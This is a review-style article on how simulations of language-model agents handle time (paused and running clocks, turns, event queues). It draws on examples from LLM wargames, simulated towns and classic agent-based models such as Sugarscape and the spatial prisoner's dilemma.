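# Turn-based and asynchronous timing in simulations of language-model agents

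## Clocks, turns and events in a simulation

Researchers put language models into wargames, markets and artificial societies to study how the models behave together. Every such simulation needs a rule for how much simulated time passes while a model decides what to do. Usually no time passes, because the program pauses the world, collects the decision and applies it before moving on. Outside a simulation, software agents act at their own speeds in a world that keeps changing while they decide, so turn-based simulations may hide some of what happens when many agents act at once.

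Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, write that most work on language-model agents assumes an environment that changes only when the agent acts. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, report the same about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and *System1-Arena* (2026) does so for tests in web browsing, text games, customer support and coding. All three assessments come from people who were building an alternative, and they rely more on well-known examples than on a count. Most of the examples have only one agent.

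### What one decision takes

A language-model agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act repeatedly. The program, which developers call a harness, turns the state of the world into text, sends the text to the model and carries out the actions in the model's reply. Each decision therefore has three parts: observation, generation and action.

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone et al., 2026) describes a typical case. Its agents are Minecraft characters who must spread out over four rooms, three with food and one, the death room, where they lose points. For each decision, the harness sends the model the character's position and health, the players nearby, any new events and the messages addressed to the character. The model replies with private thoughts, an optional chat message and optional code that moves the character or casts a vote.

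Generating the reply is the slow part of a model's response because the model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Wen and colleagues therefore approximate the response time as T = N × TPOT, where N is the number of tokens and TPOT is the time per output token. N includes the reasoning that a reasoning model writes out before its answer. The formula leaves out the time the model takes to read its input, which is short compared with the time it takes to write a long reply.

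Casey and colleagues ran one mid-sized model on their own hardware at 11 to 16.8 tokens per second. At that speed, a 1,000-token reply takes 60 to 90 seconds. They capped the model's private thoughts at 300 characters to shorten the wait. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, measured average waits from about a quarter of a second to 19 seconds across thirteen models. The fastest models score a list of permitted choices instead of writing out an answer.

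Generation latency is the time a model takes to produce a decision. The decision cycle is the time between an agent's consecutive decisions, which can be much longer than the latency if the program wakes the agent only occasionally.

### Simulated time and wall-clock time

Simulated time is the time that passes inside the simulated world. Wall-clock time is the real time the computers take to run the simulation. Gomes, Thule and colleagues (2017), in *Co-simulation*, a survey of methods for coupling simulators, write t for simulated time and τ for wall-clock time. In a real-time simulation, the two keep a fixed ratio, t = ατ, usually with α = 1, so that one simulated second takes one real second. In an as-fast-as-possible simulation, the two have no fixed relation.

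Generative Agents, a simulated town of 25 residents whose design many later projects adopted, has no fixed relation between simulated time and real time. According to *AI Metropolis* (Xie, Kang and colleagues, 2024), each step stands for ten seconds of the residents' day, whether the computers take one second or ten minutes to run it.

A simulation has a paused clock if simulated time stops while a model generates its answer, and a running clock if time continues. *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark built on a game in which two players defuse a bomb together, offers both. In one mode the bomb's timer counts down while the models write, and in the other it stops. The paused mode is useful because it separates the ability to reason well from the ability to reason quickly.

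Which model does better can depend on whether the clock is paused or running. Pan and colleagues tested models on the same video games under both conditions. With the clock paused, GPT-6.1-sol, which takes 19 seconds to respond, did better than Jev, which takes half a second, in five of six types of game. With the clock running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Each model was scored by itself, so these tests show how delay affects a single agent but not what happens among several agents with different delays.

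### Four ways to keep time

Under simultaneous turns, all agents choose actions based on the same past state, and their actions take effect together. Xie and colleagues give the standard loop, in which the program asks every agent for an action, passes the whole list to the world and adds one to the step counter. The developer has to write a rule for conflicting actions, such as which of two residents gets into a bathroom when both head for it in the same step.

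Under sequential turns, agents act one after another in a fixed or random order, and each sees what the earlier ones did. *Beyond Scaling* (2026), a study of models in zero-sum games, uses a strict version in which a model cannot generate during its opponent's turn and starts only after the game engine confirms that its own turn has begun.

An event-driven simulation jumps from one scheduled event to the next instead of advancing in fixed steps. An event can be anything that changes the world, such as a message arriving, a delivery coming in or an agent's decision taking effect. If nothing is due for three hours, the clock skips three hours. *ARE* (2025), Meta's platform for building test environments, switches to this mode whenever an agent decides to wait, so scenarios that span hours can finish in minutes. The designer of an event-driven simulation also has to choose how much simulated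 time a decision takes, which turn-based designs let them skip. If a decision takes no simulated time, the clock is paused while the agent decides; otherwise, the world can change before the decision takes effect.

The remaining option is to keep the clock running during the real time that models take to generate their responses. The Minecraft world of *Four Bridges* advances at a fixed rate, whether or not the models have responded. *ROAR* (2026), a benchmark built on multiplayer shooting games, runs the game and each agent in separate threads (parallel strands of one program), so a slow agent doesn't delay the game or the other agents. The program also needs a rule for what a character does while its model is generating a response. Wen and colleagues apply a default action, such as carrying on in the same direction. Pan and colleagues leave the last command active, so Mario may run into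 an enemy before the model outputs its next command, such as a jump.

Event-driven simulations and running clocks can both produce asynchronous timing, in which each agent acts at its own moments in simulated time and the world does not pause for it. Timing can be asynchronous even when all agents run at the same speed. On a staggered clock, for example, their decision cycles are equally long but start at different moments, so one agent might act on the minute and another on the half minute.

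### Two agents on four clocks

Suppose two agents run neighboring market stalls. Each repeatedly looks at both prices and then sets its own. Agent A needs 2 seconds per decision and agent B needs 60. On the clocks without turns, both start at the same moment.

| How the simulation keeps time | A's price changes before B's first | What B's first price responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous turns | None; both prices change together | A's opening price, still current until that moment |
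| Sequential turns, A first | 1 | A's new price |
| Event-driven, with decisions set to take 2 and 60 simulated seconds | 29, and a 30th at the same instant | A's opening price, 58 seconds out of date |
| Running clock | About 30 | A's opening price, about 58 seconds out of date |

Under either kind of turn, A and B make the same number of decisions. If both models run in parallel, A's answer is ready after 2 seconds and goes unused for the next 58. Those 58 seconds are wall-clock time and have no effect on the stalls. On a running clock, A acts about 30 times before B's first action, which is based on what B saw at the start. B's second decision is based on the prices at 60 seconds but takes effect at 120, after another 30 changes.

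The event-driven version gives the same order of events as the running clock, but the designer sets the times of 2 and 60 seconds, so they stay the same on any computer and in every rerun. On a running clock, a busy server could turn B's 60 seconds into 80. The designer could also set both times to 60. The 30-to-1 gap belongs in the simulation only if the real agents it represents would differ that much.

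Measured gaps can be much smaller. *Four Bridges* gives players 35 seconds to talk and 35 to vote. Casey and colleagues found that the fastest model had a median latency of 2.4 seconds and took a median of 13 turns per game, while the slowest had a median latency of 8.7 seconds and took a median of 4 turns. The slower models' proposals arrived after the faster models', but results followed speed only loosely. Among players who did not know which room was the death room, the fastest model entered it in 33% of runs, the second fastest in 25% and the slowest in 39%. The link between speed and results may be loose partly because the game accepted late votes for another 45 seconds.

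### Three meanings of "asynchronous"

The literature uses the word "asynchronous" for three different things, and only independent timing inside the simulated world bears on the claim about turns.

In older work on simulation, "asynchronous" means one at a time. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a review of models of how opinions spread, uses it for schemes in which the program updates a single agent per step, and "synchronous" for schemes in which all agents update at once. These are sequential and simultaneous turns. The choice between them can change a model's outcome, but an agent that updates alone still reads fresh information and acts on it instantly, so no decision takes any time.

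Programmers call software asynchronous when it carries on with other work while it waits for a slow operation. In *Asynchronous Tool Usage for Real-Time Agents*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2024) designed asynchronous voice agents that can answer a question about the weather while still preparing a travel itinerary.

A program can be non-blocking while its simulated world runs in strict steps. For example, AI Metropolis, the engine that Xie and colleagues built for towns like the one in Generative Agents, lets some residents run several steps ahead of others, but only if they are too far apart to affect each other. Two residents at different steps must be farther apart than r + (d − 1) × v, where r is how far a resident can see, d is the number of steps between them and v is the farthest that a resident or a piece of news can travel in one step. In Generative Agents, a resident sees 4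 squares and moves 1 square per step, so a resident who is ten steps ahead of another must be more than 13 squares away. The engine ran 1.3 to 4.15 times as fast as a program that synchronized all agents at every step. By design, the simulated outcome stayed the same, as did the amount of simulated time in each step.

Conversely, a program that stops and waits can produce independent timing in the simulated world. Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, measured how long the model took and then moved the simulator forward by F = ⌈t × FPS⌉ frames, where t is the wait in seconds, FPS is the number of frames per second, and the brackets mean rounding up. At 30 frames per second, B's 60-second wait would move the simulator forward 1,800 frames. With several agents, the program also needs a schedule of events to fit in what the others do during those frames. Froger and colleagues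 likewise paused the world during each response and then added a matching amount of simulated time, so that outages and rate limits at the models' providers would not distort the timing.

Some designs measure time in tokens instead of wall-clock time. In the games of Wen and colleagues, the world advances one step for every 4,000 to 32,000 tokens the agent generates, depending on the setting. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) uses a similar token clock because measured latency depends on the hardware serving the model. Wen and colleagues concede that token counts may make comparisons between models unfair, because models split text into tokens differently.

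### What turns may hide

In *Engagement Process*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) attribute the problems with turns to pairing each observation with one action. They propose treating actions and observations as two separate streams on one timeline, so that a given moment can hold three observations and no action, or an action and no new observation. The ordinary loop is the special case in which every moment holds exactly one of each.

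In a race, the outcome depends on whose action arrives first. In a turn-based simulation, the designer's ordering or collision rule determines who comes first, so an agent's speed makes no difference.

An observation is stale if it was true when the agent read it but has changed by the time the agent acts, as when B relies on A's old price. Pan and colleagues measure the delay as "action age", the time from the observation until the action takes effect. Simultaneous turns allow only a mild form of staleness, in which each agent acts without seeing what the others do in the same turn.

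An interruption is new information or an order that reaches an agent while it is thinking or acting and can change or stop what it does. If the simulation's clock pauses while a model generates, nothing can happen during that time to interrupt the model.

In a feedback loop, agents' actions change what other agents see, which changes their next actions. Such loops can form in a turn-based simulation, but each agent can contribute only one action per turn. On a running clock, two fast agents could react to each other dozens of times before a slow one responds. Loops this fast are suspected of contributing to flash crashes, in which prices fall steeply and largely recover within minutes, as US share prices did in May 2010.

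## How language-model wargames and artificial societies keep time

The best-known wargames between language models run in synchronized turns. Artificial societies are more mixed, and several recent ones let each agent act at its own times. Turns also vary in length. A turn represents a day in one wargame but ten seconds in Generative Agents, so the wargame leaves out much more of what could happen between decisions.

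### One turn per day

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put eight language-model agents in charge of eight fictional nations for 14 turns, each representing one day. Within a simulation, the same model plays all eight nations. Each day, the program sends every agent a description of the nations, a history of past events and the latest changes in figures such as military capacity. Each agent replies with up to 250 words of private reasoning and up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranges from trade agreements to nuclear attack. It can also send any number of messages, in public or to a single nation. A separate model then summarizes the consequences, and the program reveals the results to all the agents at the same time before the next day begins.

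Rivera and colleagues tested five models from 2023 in three starting situations, running each combination ten times. They scored actions by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated in some form, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in 0.1 to 0.2% of their actions, and about 7% of actions were nuclear for GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training.

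The nations act simultaneously, in turns of one day. A nation can threaten, trade and attack on the same day, but it doesn't learn what the others did until the day is over, so an offer, a reply and an acceptance take three of the fourteen days. Two nations can launch missiles at each other on the same day, each unaware of the other's launch. A nation can't detect a launch and respond before the missiles land, or call off an order it has already given. Rivera and colleagues list the assumption that actions "occur without delay" as one of their game's simplifications.

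In several runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the escalation score jumped by more than 50% in a single turn. Because no nation sees another's move until the day ends, such a jump has to come from eight separate decisions based on the previous days' news, not from a chain of reactions within the day.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of legal and moral risks in military decisions by language models, took over this design a year later, building directly on the experiment of Rivera and colleagues. It lists changes only to the nations, scenarios, actions and models.

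### Signals, accidents and deadlines

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The 21 games lasted up to 40 turns each. Every turn has three phases:

1. In the reflection phase, the model assesses the situation and how far it can trust the rival's statements.
2. In the forecast phase, it predicts the rival's next action.
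3. In the decision phase, it issues a signal, which is a public declaration of what it intends, and then picks an action. The two don't have to match.

The 30 possible actions form a ladder from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Once both sides have chosen, the program reveals the two actions, shifts territory toward the side that escalated further and reduces both sides' forces. A large enough lead in territory ends the game.

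At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear-level actions led the rival to de-escalate only 25% of the time.

Within a turn, a model can reason at length about its rival but receives no new information. The rival's signal arrives only in the next turn, along with the action it announced, so a threat can't influence the current turn. Payne describes signals in one passage as a channel within the turn, but the detailed account of the phases contradicts this.

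This delay matters most after an accident. When a model chooses an action at the nuclear level, the program has a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with one that is one to three rungs higher. Such accidents happened in 86% of the games. Only the side that suffers the accident knows that it was one. If it happens on turn 6, that side can explain it in its public statement on turn 7, but the rival reads that statement on turn 8, after choosing its action for turn 7. The rival always has to respond once without the explanation, even though a telephone call would have reached it sooner.

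The simulated length of a turn is unclear. According to the prompt for a scenario about a feared first strike, the rival may launch "within hours", and the launch may be 12 to 15 turns away. Another prompt refers to "each day of inaction". A general mobilization takes one turn, the same as recalling an ambassador.

Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, at which the side with more territory won. The other nine had only the general limit of 40 turns. The models' records against each other differed sharply between the two groups of games.

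| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Without one, it typically escalated no further than the forward deployment of tactical nuclear weapons. With one, it typically went as far as threatening strategic strikes. In one game over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", chose a limited nuclear strike and won. Two other games ended with GPT-5.2 in full strategic nuclear war. Payne's main account attributes both to accidents that escalated a less severe choice by GPT-5.2, although some footnotes describe them as the model's own decision.

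The deadline may not have caused the change. Payne concedes in a footnote that the deadlines belong to particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from the rest of the story. The scenarios with deadlines were also more frightening. In one, the model is told that hesitation means annihilation, and in another that "all options must be considered". Payne mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario in which no deadline applied and GPT-5.2 still held back. Those rounds come closer to isolating the deadline's effect, but they are not among the 21 games.

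Even if the deadline was the cause, it is counted in turns, so a model that spends ten minutes on turn 14 has as many turns left as one that spends ten seconds. The games therefore test what models do when they are running out of moves, especially when they have a last move that the rival can't answer, but not what happens when the situation gets worse while a model is still thinking.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) also removes the interaction. The prompt describes nine rounds of a crisis that Touchent wrote in advance, and the model decides only the tenth and last. The opponent therefore never responds to anything the model does, but the design isolates the effect of language very well. When victory was already certain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese.

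### Ten-second steps and hourly pulses

Park and colleagues built Generative Agents in 2023 to see whether language models with a memory, daily plans and occasional reflection would behave like believable people. They gave one agent the idea of throwing a Valentine's Day party, and over two simulated days agents spread the invitation and came to the party.

The town also has simultaneous turns, but each lasts only ten seconds, so a simulated day takes 8,640 turns, compared with one in the wargame of Rivera and colleagues. A resident can greet a neighbor and get an answer almost at once. Events within a turn have no order, and agents lose nothing by thinking slowly. That probably matters little for people who cook, chat and go to parties, but ten-second turns would be far too coarse for automated traders.

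Steps can also be too long for the behavior they simulate. *Too Human to Model* (2025), a critique of language models in social simulation, discusses models of how new ideas or products spread, in which one step often represents months or years. A conversation takes minutes, so if two neighbors talk once per yearly step, that one conversation has to represent a year of changing opinions.

A more recent simulated town combines turns with independent timing. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, placed 100 agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 real places to work, shop and eat. The agents made 2.44 million decisions across 91 runs, the longest of which covered 26 simulated weeks.

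The town has two clocks. The world clock advances in pulses of one simulated hour. At each pulse, the program carries out scheduled changes and records the state of the town. Within each hour, the agents wake, reason and act at different moments. A café owner could raise a price early in the hour, and a customer who woke later in the same hour could see the new price and walk out.

The agents made little use of this freedom. Regmi and colleagues compared two flows of tourists, one twelve times as large as the other. Business revenue was 4.62 times as high with the larger flow, but wages barely differed. Owners changed the prices of only 0.3% of menu items. Agents who received a cash grant still held 96.7% of it after 311 simulated hours. Across all runs, an agent made about 0.6 decisions per simulated hour, and the town's agents together made about 18 price changes in a typical run. Letting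 agents react quickly doesn't make them do so if they rarely act on prices at all. The logs also record only the hourly pulse in which each action occurred, so it is hard to work out who reacted to whom within the hour.

### How common turns are

*Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents* (2026) says that the simulators behind most work with language-model agents typically schedule decisions on "a synchronous turn-based or round-robin clock", and connects this with unrealistic timing in the results. Real people act in bursts, sending many messages in a few minutes and then none for hours. Agents on a regular clock spread their actions out much more evenly, unless the designer adds a mechanism by which one action makes further actions more likely for a while.

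That is a judgment by specialists, with no count behind it. The nearest thing to a count comes from La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*. They argue that people who build systems of several language models ignore decades of earlier research on multi-agent systems. As part of the argument, they classified the environments in about 110 papers on benchmarks and evaluations from 2023 to April 2025, as far as the papers described them. They used five dimensions:

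- how much of the environment an agent can observe
- how predictable the environment is
- whether successive states depend on each other
- whether the environment changes in discrete steps or continuously
- how far agents can modify it

Most of the environments were discrete. Most were also deterministic and only partly observable, and their states depended on earlier ones.

"Discrete" is much broader than "turn-based", however, because an event-driven simulation is also discrete but can give every agent its own timing. The classification doesn't record whether agents wait for each other, whether they act together or one after another, or whether the world pauses while a model generates its response. The sample consists of benchmarks and evaluations, which overlap only partly with wargames and artificial societies.

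La Malfa and colleagues searched separately for asynchrony and found 22 works that explicitly model or discuss it, in a field for which one reading list has more than 1,400 articles. They write that agents typically work in strict sequence or in parallel, and rarely as independent processes that can start and finish at any time. They add that when developers do include asynchrony, they build it out of conversations and software that wasn't designed for it.

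The 22 entries listed as asynchronous are probably too many for the present purpose. They include Generative Agents, which *Time to Talk* (2025), a study of group chat, cites as an example of predefined turns. They also include an experiment with a version of Diplomacy, a board game in which all players write their orders for a turn and reveal them together. As in much of the literature, "asynchronous" here seems to cover several things besides independent timing in the simulated world. If so, turns dominate this literature even more than the figure suggests.

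The premise therefore looks right up to early 2025, although nobody has measured it. It is weaker for later artificial societies.

### Simulations in which agents keep their own time

Social media suits asynchronous timing because nobody is online all the time. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) simulates 20,000 users in the weeks before an election. At the end of each session, a user states when it intends to log in next, and the program randomly shifts that time to represent everyday interruptions. The simulation was designed to replicate a Facebook experiment in which people voted more often after seeing that their friends had voted. In the simulation, messages showing that friends had voted raised turnout by an average of 5.6%, compared with 1.2% for a plain appeal to vote.

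This is only a partial exception. Users choose which rounds to take part in, but the simulation still runs in rounds that each stand for a day. In each round, the program selects the users whose login time has passed, and it updates the posts and connections at the end. Two users who log in on the same day therefore can't read each other's new posts until a later round.

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) presents Light Society, an event-driven simulation that gives every interaction a timestamp and places it in a queue. OASIS, a social-media simulator for up to a million agents, has a component that manages time and keeps only some agents active at once, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

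*AIvilization v0* (2026) describes a society that runs in continuous simulated time. Each agent makes decisions on its own schedule, which depends on how long its last action took and on events such as a failed plan. Other agents use up shared resources between its decisions, so it often finds a different world from the one it planned for. At least in the formal description, deciding takes no simulated time. An agent observes the world and commits to an action at the same instant, so its observations can't go out of date while it decides.

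Running clocks are most common where people or video games set the pace. The agent in *Time to Talk* plays Mafia, a party game of hidden roles, in a live chat with human players. It repeatedly asks a language model whether to speak now, and has it write a message only when the answer is yes. *Parallelized Planning-Acting for Efficient LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Minecraft* (2025) splits each agent into a planning thread and an acting thread, so that a character can keep moving while its model plans. According to the paper, most earlier frameworks for changing environments plan and act in sequence.

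A brief, narrow search of preprints found no wargame that simulates an international crisis with a running or event-driven clock, which is weak evidence that none exists. The closest design is the real-time mode of *Beyond Scaling*, the study of zero-sum games whose other mode uses strict turns. In real-time mode, the agent keeps checking the state of the game and acts on what it finds without waiting for a turn, and it can order several units to move at once. But the game is a contest on a map, with no diplomacy or escalation ladder.

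### Why designers choose turns

One reason to use turns is that they make the cost of a run predictable. A 14-day run of the eight-nation wargame needs 112 decisions from the nations, plus the daily summaries. With a running clock, the number of decisions would depend on how fast the models were. Rivera and colleagues stopped at 14 days because longer runs were too expensive and shorter ones revealed too little.

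With a large population, though, giving every agent a turn can require many more model calls. Shirani and Bayati needed somewhat more than 600,000 calls for a set of five runs. A single run would have taken that many if all 20,000 users had logged in on each of the last 30 days. Letting most users stay offline reduces the number of calls, and a designer can do that with or without a shared turn.

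Turns also make experiments easier to repeat. If the simulation waits for every answer, a slow server can't change who acts first. An event queue can do the same, and Light Society uses one so that simultaneous events always resolve in the same way. Language models still vary from run to run. La Malfa and colleagues point out that many do so even on settings meant to remove randomness, and Rivera and colleagues ran each of their setups ten times.

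Taking turns also treats fast and slow models equally. In Payne's games, each model gets one action per turn, however long it takes to answer. With a running clock, a model that reasons at length could lose a crisis simply because its rival moved several times before it answered, much as the slower but stronger model lost in the video games of Pan and colleagues. But pausing the clock is a drawback if the aim is to predict what happens when governments or companies deploy models of different speeds.

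Language models also suit turn-based timing. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) points out that developers built them to process sequences and trained them on turn-based interaction. One prompt and one reply make a natural turn, and libraries such as Concordia supply ready-made engines for running the loop of turns. Turns are more a convenience than a necessity, since the same paper proposes a way to make existing models asynchronous without further training.

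Wargames ran in turns long before language models played them. Rivera and colleagues took guidance from handbooks on wargame design, and their summarizing model acts as the umpire. Payne gives a more theoretical reason for using turns, comparing the games to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Simultaneous moves force each leader to predict what the rival will do instead of reacting to it. If the leaders moved in sequence, Payne argues, the uncertainty would disappear and they could solve the crisis by working backward from the end. This is a good argument for simultaneous turns over sequential ones, but not for turns over a running clock, since leaders on a running clock would also have to act without knowing what the rival was about to do. They would also have to decide how long they could safely wait.

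## What changes when agents stop updating at the same moment

Suppose agents A and B each copy the other's opinion whenever they update. A starts with yes and B with no. If they update at the same time, they swap opinions, swap back on the next turn, and continue this way forever. If they update one at a time, starting with A, A copies B's no. They then agree, so neither changes again.

Both agents are equally fast and follow the same rule in both versions. Only the order of updates differs, so the endless swapping comes from the simultaneous turns. Turn-based timing can therefore add behavior to a simulation as well as hide it.

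A little irregularity in timing is enough to stop the swapping. Suppose each agent updates with probability p at each step, independently of the other. The two agree as soon as exactly one of them updates, which has probability 2p(1 − p) at each step. This is zero when p = 1, but 0.18 when p = 0.9, so in that case they agree after five or six steps on average. *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games*, which studies how players on a network settle on one of two strategies, updates one random player at a time to keep the group from getting trapped in oscillations.

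### Population swings in an artificial society

Lawson and Park (2000), in *Asynchronous Time Evolution in an Artificial Society Mode*, suspected a timing artifact in a much richer model. They were trying to replicate the large waves of population growth and decline that Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell reported in 1996 in Sugarscape, an artificial society whose agents follow simple rules and use no language model. The agents live on a grid, move to the richest free square they can see, gather its resource, consume some to stay alive, and reproduce.

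Lawson and Park built their own version with only movement, reproduction and regrowth of the resource. They put 400 agents on a 50 × 50 grid with two rich areas. Agents could see one to six squares and lived for 60 to 100 units of time. Lawson and Park then ran the same rules under two schemes:

- In the synchronous scheme, every agent acts once in a short window at each whole unit of time, in random order.
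- In the asynchronous scheme, each agent waits a random time before it acts again, on average one unit.

An agent averages one action per unit of time under both schemes, so a difference in speed can't explain a difference in results.

The population kept swinging widely under the synchronous scheme, but under the asynchronous scheme it usually settled at a stable level after some early swings. Lawson and Park found much the same on a 100 × 100 grid with 1,600 agents, and in runs of 25,000 units of time instead of 2,500. The results were also similar when they drew the waiting times from several other distributions with the same average. Irregular timing in general therefore seems to have stabilized the population, rather than one particular kind of randomness.

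The rules can produce large swings without a shared tick, but they rarely do. On the small grid, 4 of 100 random seeds produced them with random timing. In one of these runs the swings never faded, and the population died out at about time 45,000. On the large grid, none of the 100 seeds did this.

Lawson and Park conjecture that synchronous timing was also the main cause of the waves in Epstein and Axtell's book. Their evidence is indirect because they couldn't reproduce the original result. The book doesn't say how much of the resource each square could hold, and the waves depend heavily on starting conditions that Lawson and Park couldn't determine. Kehoe (2015), in *The Specification of Sugarscape*, writes that researchers also disagree about the exact meaning of the rules, which makes replication difficult. Lawson and Park's version may therefore differ from the original in ways nobody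 has noticed.

The word "synchronous" is also misleading here, because agents in Lawson and Park's synchronous scheme take sequential turns in random order. The original Sugarscape worked the same way. Epstein and Axtell state, in a footnote that Kehoe quotes, that only one agent is active at any instant. The swings therefore can't have the same cause as the swapping of the two copying agents, which both act on the same past state. They seem to come from giving every agent exactly one action per tick, though Lawson and Park don't explain how this produces waves. Shuffling the agents before each turn may therefore not be enough to prevent the swings, since it stops the same agent from always going first but still has every agent act once per tick.

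### Cooperation on a grid

A better-known dispute concerns the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Martin Nowak and Robert May reported in 1992 that cooperation can survive among players who have no memory and only copy the most successful player nearby. They placed the players on a grid, where everyone played against their neighbors and then updated their choices at the same moment. Clusters of cooperators survived among the defectors and formed constantly changing patterns.

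Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, reran the computations updating one player on the grid at a time, and defection took over. They argued that a digital computer can impose a timing on a simulated system that the real system doesn't have, since the members of a real population don't all change strategy at the same moment.

Nowak and May, with Sebastian Bonhoeffer, replied in 1994 that cooperators can also survive when agents don't update simultaneously, for some payoffs and rules of imitation. This is compatible with Huberman and Glance's finding that the original outcome depended on simultaneous updating in the case they tested. The exchange doesn't settle whether space helps cooperation in general, but it shows that results from a single timing scheme are weak evidence that it does.

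Saif and Gade (2009) later studied a scheme between synchronous and asynchronous updating in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates*. They found evidence for a first-order phase transition, in which the population jumps from one kind of outcome to another instead of shifting gradually. Near such a jump, a small change in the setup can change which outcome occurs.

Simultaneous updating can also inhibit cooperation. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind the same snowdrift. Each would rather let the other shovel, but shoveling alone is better than staying stuck. According to *Cooperation in structured populations*, a page in EvoLudo's online guide to evolutionary games, placing players on a grid or network promotes cooperation in this game if they update asynchronously but inhibits it if they update simultaneously. This holds for players who cooperate with a certain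 probability instead of always or never.

In other games the scheme hardly matters. *Evolution of Cooperation in Spatial Traveler's Dilemma Game* covers a game in which two travelers claim compensation and the one who claims less earns a bonus. The results on a grid were very similar under both schemes. Knowing that a simulation uses simultaneous turns is therefore not enough to predict whether its results are biased, or in which direction.

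### Copying a random neighbor

The voter model extends the example of the two copying agents to a network. Each member holds one of two opinions and, when it updates, copies a neighbor chosen at random. Any finite group eventually reaches consensus by chance, so the interesting question is whether the rules lead a large group toward consensus or let both opinions persist.

Fernández-Gracia, Eguíluz and San Miguel (2013), in *Timing interactions in social simulations*, compared three standard update schemes: one agent at a time in random order, one at a time in fixed order, and all at once. They tried each on three kinds of network and ran it 1,000 times. None of the schemes pushed the group toward consensus, but they differed in how long consensus took. For a fully connected group of 1,000 agents, their fitted formulas give a typical time to consensus of roughly 500 rounds for random order,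 250 for fixed order and 950 for simultaneous updates.

The agents in this group don't swap endlessly when they update simultaneously, probably because each one picks a new neighbor at random every time, which isn't possible with only two agents.

All three schemes have agents update at a steady average rate, whereas real people act in bursts. Fernández-Gracia and colleagues therefore also tested agents that become less likely to update the longer they have been inactive. An agent updates with probability 1/τ, where τ is the number of steps since its last event, so after ten steps its chance is one in ten. The researchers defined an "event" in two ways.

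In one version, τ counts the time since the agent's last update, whether or not its opinion changed. This slows the dynamics, but the two opinions still coexist in a large group.

In the other version, τ counts the time since the agent last changed its opinion, and the group does move toward consensus. An agent that has held an opinion for a long time rarely reconsiders it, so blocks of agreement become stable, while agents on the borders between blocks keep updating. Consensus forms so slowly that the average time to reach it is infinite.

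In the voter model, the order of updates affects only the speed, but a link between an agent's opinion and its timing changes the outcome. Simulations of language-model agents can contain similar links. In *AIvilization v0*, for example, a failed plan prompts a new decision. Replacing turns with such wake-up rules removes one possible source of artifacts but may add another.

### A test on language models

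All of these agents follow fixed rules. The closest thing to a direct test on language models is *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), in which groups of 32 agents discussed a question with two possible answers, either a political statement or a math problem. Each agent had its own persona or, for math, a worked solution to a different problem. Each also had friendly or unfriendly ties to some of the others.

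Each discussion lasted eight rounds. In each round, every agent read the latest messages from its neighbors, gave its answer and wrote a two-sentence message for the next round. To reduce noise, the program sampled each answer five times and used the majority. Agents remembered nothing from earlier rounds.

In the main experiment, 9,600 groups of agents based on four small models updated simultaneously. Groups typically started undecided and became more convinced as they talked. In most settings, the largest share of agents never changed sides. The next largest share were "oscillators", which changed sides more than twice.

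The two copying agents would also count as oscillators, so some of this behavior could be an artifact. The formula that El and colleagues use to describe their groups makes the problem clear. It comes from the physics of magnets and assigns each state of the group an energy, which stands for the social pressure on its members:

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ − Σᵢ gᵢ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is agent i's opinion, +1 or −1. Jᵢⱼ is +1 for a friendly tie, −1 for an unfriendly one and 0 for none, and gᵢ is the agent's own leaning. Agents tend to move toward states with lower energy. For two friendly agents with no leanings, the formula reduces to E = −s₁s₂, which is 1 when they disagree and −1 when they agree. If they disagree and only one updates, the energy falls from 1 to −1 and the pair settles. If both update together, they swap opinions and the energy stays at 1. El and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that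 synchronized updates can create such oscillations.

They also ran an asynchronous variant, using only GPT-4o-mini. They divided each of the eight steps into 1,000 slots and gave every agent a probability of 0.0005 of updating in each slot. Each agent updated at random moments, on average 0.5 times per step, and never at the same instant as another. An agent that updated late in a step could read messages others had written earlier in the same step.

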